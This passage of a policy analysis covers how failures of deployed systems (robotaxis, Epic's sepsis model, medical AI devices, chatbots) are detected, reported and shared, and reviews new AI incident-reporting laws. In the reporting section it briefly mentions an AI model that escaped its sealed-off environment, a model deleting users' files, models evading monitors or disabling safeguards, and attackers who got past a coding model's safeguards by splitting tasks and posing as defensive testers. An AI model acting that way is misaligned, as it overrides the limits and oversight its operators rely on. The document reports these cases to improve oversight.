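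Cruise had withheld the fact most useful to other companies, that its car tried to pull over with a person underneath. A rival might learn little from a crash that another driver started, but any company could check whether its own cars would do the same. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA in 2024 for its incomplete reports. The state's response hurt the company far more. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

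Companies can also legally keep much of a crash report from the public. In its 2025 reports on robotaxi crashes in Austin, Tesla marked the description of each crash as confidential business information. It also withheld the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The public could see when and in which city a crash happened, how fast the car was going and how badly anyone was hurt, but often not why the car crashed. Waymo publishes its descriptions. NHTSA can read the full reports and act on them, but researchers and rival companies can't learn from what Tesla withholds.

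### California, Texas and Arizona

NHTSA does not approve driverless technology in advance, so the states decide whether a company needs permission. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The DMV also approves where a company may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. When Waymo wanted to carry passengers in a larger area and in a new type of vehicle, it had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the commission, according to a letter from the commission (Huneycutt, 2026). Rules adopted in 2026 let emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars and require companies to report more data, according to Sierra Daily News.

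Arizona mostly relies on written statements from companies that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. For years, Texas required no special permit for driverless cars and barred its cities from regulating them. A 2025 law introduced state authorisation, but companies obtain it largely by certifying their own compliance. The state can suspend an authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

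The clearest difference was in the power to stop the cars. In November 2025 the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon on school days until it had fixed the bus problem. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused, and the district could not force it to comply. A year later California took Waymo off its freeways with one order.

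California's permits did not prevent the freeway failures, though, and Waymo's cars entered construction zones there as well as in Phoenix. These cases are weak evidence that approval before use catches such faults, but better evidence for the value of letting a regulator halt part of a service once it has seen a problem. Waymo responded to California's order by suspending freeway rides everywhere, which probably also protected road workers in states that had taken no action.

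Halting a service puts passengers at greater risk if they then travel with more dangerous drivers. The freeway ban could therefore cause more injuries than it prevents. Defenders of Waymo could cite its 82% figure as evidence, but that figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and the company had offered freeway rides to the public for less than eight months of the period. A separate comparison of freeway miles would be a better test, particularly if it counted injuries to road workers.

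### Conditions that made learning possible

Experience with robotaxis supports the claim that varied use reveals failures that earlier testing missed. But this learning depended on conditions that many AI products lack. A parent or a police officer can see that a car has passed a school bus's stop arm or driven between cones without any technical training, and people with cameras and no ties to Waymo noticed many of these failures.

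It was also clear that Waymo had to act, because it develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service. It could not blame a customer for installing an update badly, and NHTSA knew where to send its questions. Waymo could also change the whole fleet from one place. That let it restrict thousands of cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but it had let a faulty update spread the school-bus problem across the fleet.

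Compulsory reports gave outsiders a record that did not depend entirely on Waymo's goodwill, and Cruise's loss of its permits gave other companies a strong reason to report fully. Yet almost a year after Waymo finished installing the school-bus fix, NHTSA was still trying to establish whether it had worked. Developers of most other AI systems have much weaker reporting duties.

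## Failures that are hard to see in hospital software and companion chatbots

Hospital software and chatbots seldom fail as visibly as robotaxis do. When software fails to warn a doctor about a sick patient, there is nothing to see. The patient may get worse, but sick patients often do. A chatbot may deepen someone's despair, but that person may have been in despair already. People can use either kind of product for years without learning how much harm it does.

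### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals were using early sepsis detection tools that the FDA had not reviewed.

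Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

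Wong and colleagues report that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while flagging 18% of all patients. It caught 33% of the cases, somewhat better than the roughly 18% it would have caught by flagging the same number of patients at random. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one. Most of the patients with sepsis it flagged received timely antibiotics anyway. It identified only 183 who had not, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

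Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases doctors will recognise and when. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

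Another study had similar results. The model did no better than chance when researchers used only its scores from before doctors had begun tests or treatment, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that the model was using signs of doctors' own suspicions in the records. Doctors order a blood culture when a patient already has symptoms, so a model that uses the order may only be reflecting their judgment.

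Accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is probably because a cancer patient's blood count or temperature can be abnormal for many reasons, so the same reading is weaker evidence of sepsis. Hospitals' testing habits could matter too. If one hospital orders cultures for every fever and another only for its sickest patients, a culture order is weaker evidence of sepsis at the first hospital.

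### Why years of use did not expose the problem

When the software missed a case of sepsis, it produced no error message. Staff recognised the sepsis later, or the patient deteriorated, and neither event revealed that the software had failed. Staff could dismiss a false alarm as routine, since every sepsis tool produces many of them. An alert that arrived after a doctor already suspected sepsis looked like a success.

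To discover the fault, a hospital would have had to list every patient who developed sepsis, decide when each case began, and compare those times with the scores. Health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Outsiders had little to check because Epic's performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed, as the Michigan researchers noted in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

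Even a hospital that keeps careful records can misjudge a model's accuracy, because doctors act on its alerts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that the better a model is at preventing emergencies, the less accurate it can look. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and a model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 60 emergencies. The hospital then records 70 patients who deteriorated, 30 of whom the model had flagged. The model's apparent detection rate has fallen from 60% to 43%, and the share of its alerts that look correct has fallen from 30% to 15%, although those alerts helped doctors prevent 30 emergencies. A hospital that took these figures at face value might switch the model off.

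Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction look correct. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct either error.

A hospital could withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and see how well the hidden scores predicted what happened to them. This would give accurate figures, but once doctors rely on the alerts, it could put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating statistically what would have happened without the alerts. Their method recovered the model's true accuracy in simulations. In a real hospital, it would require knowing every factor that affects both who gets treated and who gets worse, and nobody can verify that none is missing. Measuring accuracy is much easier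 before doctors see any of the software's output, in a shadow run like the one in the AI Airlock.

### A second version and new guidance

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The range was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

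Supporters of permissive deployment can reasonably count this as learning from use, because the new version addressed faults that outside studies had found in the old one. But the new version still has serious limits. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases arose in that period.

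The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's performance. Only the new version sent alerts while the old one ran in the background, and those alerts could have influenced the orders that define sepsis, although the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, because wide use had made the best test impractical.

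The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. The improvement has spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Regulators have clarified the rules since then. US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the reasons for its advice. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device. A revision in January 2026 relaxed parts of this, but Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it wasn't a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Under the revised guidance, which isn't legally binding, software that alerts doctors to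 sepsis still counts as a device because doctors have too little time to check the reasoning behind an urgent alarm.

The FDA now regulates software less strictly when it predicts distant events. It does not intend to enforce its device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary measurements such as weight and blood pressure, but it does intend to enforce them for one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. This makes sense if urgency is the main danger. But if silent errors are the concern, long-term predictions may need the stricter rules, since a doctor who gets a bad one may wait years for any sign that it was wrong.

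Review takes time too. Bayesian Health applied for clearance of its sepsis software in March 2025 and received it almost 14 months later, at the end of April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%. If the software works, some patients probably suffered from the wait for clearance.

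### What reports and recalls catch

Approval doesn't guarantee good evidence. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined the evidence for these devices and put their main result in the title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of the devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Much therefore depends on what people notice after the devices go on sale.

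Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mostly a machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These two devices may be worse than other products, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting. Nobody can tell which from the reports, because they don't include how often people used each device.

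The reports were also incomplete. None gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date, so an investigator could hardly tell whether a device was failing at one kind of hospital. Two reports were classified as deaths, but both described deaths unrelated to the device.

The form covers malfunctions, so it suits broken equipment better than inaccurate predictions. An AI model can work exactly as designed and still become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed. Babic and colleagues point out that this gradual decline doesn't fit the FDA's categories. A doctor who sees one wrong prediction has no malfunction to report, since every such tool is sometimes wrong. The decline shows up only when somebody compares error rates over time.

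Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no entry in either of the public warning systems they searched, the FDA's report database and a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. They matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some.

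*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Many of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement that a clinical test might have found first, although quick recalls could also mean that companies are learning quickly. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

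Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but this gap shrank substantially and became quite uncertain after they adjusted for other differences between devices. Neither study shows that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

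### Chatbots and people in distress

Many people confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others use companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Families and journalists covering their lawsuits have made individual cases public. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, from the Australian Psychological Society, recounts one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. But only the company running a chatbot could count such conversations across its whole service.

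In September 2025, OpenAI announced new protections, including sending some conversations that showed acute distress to models that apply safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

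These figures are rough, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 900 people in crisis and almost 10,000 who aren't. Counting every flag as a crisis would overestimate the total about 11-fold. The count could also be too low, since some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

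OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in these areas. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion. But different methods found fewer poor replies, which is fairly good evidence that the replies improved.

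The improvement in the model's replies is much weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm, because OpenAI measured what the model wrote and did not follow users afterwards. Better replies might prevent crises, or they might make little difference to someone who is already very ill. The improvement also may not have lasted in every area. In later figures from Williams and colleagues, replies that encouraged emotional reliance more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

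### What the lawsuits can establish

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. No court has established these allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), which adds that the company also faces dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users.

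These suits seek a remedy after harm, an approach Thierer prefers to prior approval. They might produce useful knowledge, especially if the courts make OpenAI disclose internal records of what it knew and when. But they may not settle how much harm ChatGPT caused. The states' main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and created a public nuisance, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A court could decide that the company's advertising was misleading without deciding whether the chatbot made suicide more common, and a settlement might resolve even fewer questions.

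A company's collapse is also poor evidence that its product caused harm, because a business can fail from legal costs, weak revenue or a damaged reputation whether or not it did. Character.AI, a companion service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In December the company said that a buyer would take over the service and its data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Excluding them protects children's privacy, but it leaves the new owner with less information about the users whose deaths prompted the lawsuits.

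A single case can still prove that a system failed. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal person to die, the chatbot has failed, whatever that person would otherwise have done, and its developer can fix the fault without waiting for statistics. Estimating how many deaths such faults cause, or whether a safeguard prevents any, requires statistics.

### Crises that would have happened anyway

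Roughly ten in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same suicide rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, about 80,000 would die by suicide in a year, or some 1,500 a week. Many would leave behind conversations about their distress. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 4,000 more or fewer deaths a year. Grieving families could find disturbing transcripts in either case, so counting those transcripts would not show whether the chatbot had increased or reduced suicides.

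Comparing users with non-users gives only limited evidence of a chatbot's effect. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so heavy users could have more crises even if the chatbot helped them. But people too ill to use a chatbot would raise the crisis rate among non-users. Researchers can adjust for age or past illness, but they rarely know everything that led someone to start a conversation.

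Defenders of wide use argue that lawsuits and news reports give a one-sided picture, because someone who felt better after talking to ChatGPT, or who called a helpline it suggested, has no reason to sue. OpenAI believes its chatbot can give people a supportive space. Real use clearly contributed to the company's safeguards. OpenAI used real conversations to define the problems, consulted more than 170 clinicians, and added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to its standard tests for new models. No laboratory could have estimated how many users would bring these problems to a chatbot.

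This is a good reason not to assume that the overall effect is harmful. But measuring the benefits requires a comparison group, just as measuring the harms does, because some people would have felt better or called the helpline anyway. The safeguards also came late. OpenAI added those two standard tests almost three years after it released ChatGPT, when hundreds of millions of people were already using it every week.

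### What a designed study would add

A company could learn whether a safeguard works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing the two groups' outcomes. Random assignment would make the groups similar in loneliness, illness and other respects, so a difference in outcomes would probably come from the safeguard. Companies already run A/B tests to see which version people prefer, but to test a safeguard they would have to measure users' wellbeing, for example with surveys or, where users agree, health records.

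The number of people a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group, where p is the share who have the outcome and d is the difference to be detected. If 5% of users report severe distress in a survey and a safeguard lowers this to 4.5%, a trial would need about 30,000 people per group to detect the change, and a company with a large chatbot service could recruit them in minutes. Detecting a 5% change in a suicide rate of ten per 100,000 a year would take about 64 million people per group for a year. Only the largest companies have that many users, so for the rarest harms a huge service can provide knowledge that a small pilot can't, but only if it assigns users at random and has some way of finding out who died.

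Withholding a promising safeguard from half of all users raises an ethical objection. The objection is weaker when a company can't release the safeguard to everyone at once, because some users have to wait anyway and the company could choose them at random. Independent reviewers could stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. Nobody should run the trial if the safeguard's benefit is already obvious, as it is for not encouraging a suicidal person to die.

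A much simpler study was enough to test the sepsis model. Hundreds of hospitals had the software, but Michigan's researchers needed less than a year of records from a single health system to show how often it failed. They used their own definition of sepsis instead of Epic's, ignored scores that came after doctors had acted, and checked both the patients the model had flagged and those it hadn't. If another hundred hospitals had used the alerts without those checks, the model would have missed many more cases without giving anyone a better estimate of how many it missed.

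## How failures are recorded, reported and shared

Michigan's researchers published their results, so every hospital with Epic's sepsis model could learn from them. But a company that finds a fault in its own AI product can often keep it secret. Other companies may then repeat the failure, and society learns much less from wide deployment than the number of failures would suggest.

### How people find failures, and who hears about them

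Users notice failures that annoy or alarm them, such as a deleted database, more readily than fluent wrong answers. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI tool was involved. Complaints usually go to the company, which decides whether anyone else hears about them. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems.

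Companies also use software to review conversations. Fast filters screen messages as they arrive, slower classifiers re-examine the ones that look suspicious, and other programs search stored logs for patterns. Software can review far more conversations than people can, but most classifiers look only for already defined problems, and staff have to check what the software flags. The results normally stay inside the company.

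In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool it built to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users, because describing a tiny group might identify someone. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

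Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. It uncovered a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. But Clio protects privacy by leaving out groups with too few users, which also hides rare failures. If the minimum were 100 users, even a serious fault that affected 30 people would not appear. A summary may also record that Claude explained a drug dose without recording that the dose was wrong. Anthropic publishes some overall findings, but outsiders can't run their own searches.

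Some developers publish threat reports about criminals and spies who misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing. Another developer could use those details to search its own traffic for similar attacks. Threat reports cover only the misuse a company caught and chose to publish, and they leave out failures in which nobody meant harm.

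Independent auditors can look for problems a company has overlooked and check whether it keeps its promises. But they depend on the access the company gives them, and a yearly audit can miss a fault that appears the following week. The company may publish only a summary of the audit. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 includes independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has founded a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help review developers' safety plans.

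Outside researchers can test a public chatbot, but they can't see how other people use it unless those people share their conversations, as WildChat's users did. Testing can also break a company's terms of service, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outside evaluators who test in good faith.

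Often no single organisation has all the evidence of a failure. If a travel app built on another company's model books the wrong flights, the app's maker receives the complaints, while the model's developer may see only ordinary requests. The developer may also be receiving similar requests from 50 other apps with the same fault. Somebody has to combine these records to discover that the apps share one problem.

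### Why incident databases can't give failure rates

Public incident databases collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and runs a leaderboard to encourage them. The OECD's incident monitor uses a machine-learning model to find incidents in news reports. Anyone can read these databases, so a developer planning a medical chatbot can look up how earlier ones failed.

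The number of cases in an incident database is a poor guide to how often a product fails. Suppose product A handles 100 million requests and fails seriously once per million, while product B handles one million requests and fails 20 times per million. A has 100 failures and B has 20. If journalists report 10% of A's failures, because A is famous, and 5% of B's, the database will contain ten incidents for A and one for B. A will look ten times worse, although B fails 20 times as often per request.

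In the example, journalists select which failures to report, and the database contains no count of total use. Either problem can also distort a trend. If recorded incidents double in a year while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, provided that journalists still report the same share of failures. That share may shrink, since the hundredth lawyer to cite an invented court case is less newsworthy than the first.

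Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events two lists have both missed. Suppose one database has 300 incidents from a given year, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there were about 1,000 in total. But two databases that depend on the same newspapers will tend to include the same famous cases, so the true total would probably be higher. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how much the AI systems were used.

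What counts as one incident is also unclear. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated occurrences of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments. Databases also classify incidents differently, with some categories describing why a system failed and others describing the harm it did. Nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole AI Incident Database, so a search by cause may miss relevant cases.

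### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study how often there is public evidence of legal and voluntary safeguards when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records, kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed categories such as deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that the organisations involved had complied with provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary American framework.

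In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, there was no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of the incidents that the Act's reporting provision would cover, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report. In 57.5% of all the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or withdrawn, though usually only after harm had occurred. Internal monitoring detected just 24 incidents, or 5%.

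These figures don't show how often companies broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply to these incidents, and a news story could easily omit a confidential report to an authority. The 5% figure is probably too low, since Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that problems a company finds and fixes itself may never become public.

They also found at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But they had used the way an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring would tend to score well by definition. The gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improves other behaviour. The study does show that the public record usually contains little about monitoring, which another company would need to know about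 to catch the same fault sooner.

### What the new laws require

Governments can require companies to report failures, as NHTSA did for robotaxi crashes. Broader reporting duties for AI are newer. The terms below come from Counsel Stack's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Sidhu and colleagues' account of the EU's AI Act.

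| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Events | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
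| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| What is published | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 | No general duty to publish reports |

Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations would have no duty to report, though California encourages it to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

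Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many well-known failures fall far short of this. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted users' files, nor the OpenAI model that escaped its sealed-off environment was reported to have injured anyone. The escape would therefore qualify only under the rule on deception, which requires that the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets these conditions, and outsiders may never learn that it happened.

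New York's shorter deadline could help the authorities respond to an attack that is still going on. It makes less difference to failures that nobody notices at first, because in both states the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe it happened. The silent evaluation faults in *Evaluation Blindness* took a median of a month to detect, so cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have shortened the total delay between fault and report by only about a quarter.

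California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's penalty clause covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

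Members of the public can also report incidents to either state, but they can't obtain the reports through records requests. California may send the reports, possibly with parts removed, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies (CalMatters, 2025). New York may send them to other government bodies. Neither law sets out a way to warn other developers directly, so they would have to rely mainly on the annual summary. They would learn very little about how to prevent deception from an anonymised statement that two models had deceived their developers.

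EU rules cover a wider range of harms. Unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool could count as a serious incident even if it injured no one. But the rules exclude near misses, and amendments in July 2026 left the status of the reporting duty unclear. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety law until 2 August 2028.

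Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date did not change. The duty may therefore already apply, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

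Even complete reports may be hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's draft form has a field for when an incident ended but doesn't define what counts as the end. One company might give the date the harm stopped and another the date it repaired the system, which could be months later.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

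The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon created a reporting programme for near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA hears about the violation from someone else. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

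Denmark provides more direct evidence that protection raises reporting. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase also doesn't mean that flying became 60 times more dangerous. Counts of voluntary reports, like counts of news stories, don't measure failure rates, but the reports can warn other people about a dangerous approach or a misleading instruction.

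Requiring people to report failures may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people who must report adverse reactions to vaccines don't do so. They expect reporting to work better when those involved share an interest in reducing a risk, or when the law protects people who report.

### Would competing AI companies report?

The comparison with aviation works best for individual employees. Like a pilot who flew too low, an engineer who sees a model evade its monitor may fear losing their job for reporting it. California forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large frontier developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections may get more information to managers and the state, but managers still have to decide whether to tell competitors.

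Suppose each of ten companies finds one fault a year that the other nine share. Learning about a fault saves each competitor $2 million, but publishing it costs the finder $5 million in lost customers and lawsuits. If all ten publish, each gains $18 million from the others' reports and loses $5 million from its own, a net gain of $13 million. Yet each would be $5 million better off if it kept quiet while the others published. Confidential reporting might reduce the cost of sharing to $500,000, but a company would still save that amount by staying silent.

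A small fine would not change this. If an omission has a 10% chance of being discovered, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, less than the cost of even a confidential report in this example. Damage to a company's reputation could be a much stronger deterrent, as it was for Cruise. Companies also share some interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against AI in general.

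Near misses are also easier to define in aviation than in AI. Controllers can measure whether two aircraft came closer than the minimum distance allowed. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user ignores it, the near miss may go unnoticed. AI developers would first have to agree on which events are worth reporting, such as an agent using credentials it was not given or disabling a safeguard.

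Cybersecurity may be a closer model for AI than aviation. Software companies compete but often warn each other about weaknesses, partly because the same attackers threaten them all. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could spread some lessons faster than the state laws would, but members choose what to share, and developers outside the group may hear nothing.

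A neutral body could collect near misses confidentially and send technical warnings to every developer, while governments still required reports of serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also recommend letting agencies share anonymised findings with other companies that could benefit.

### Objections to sharing more

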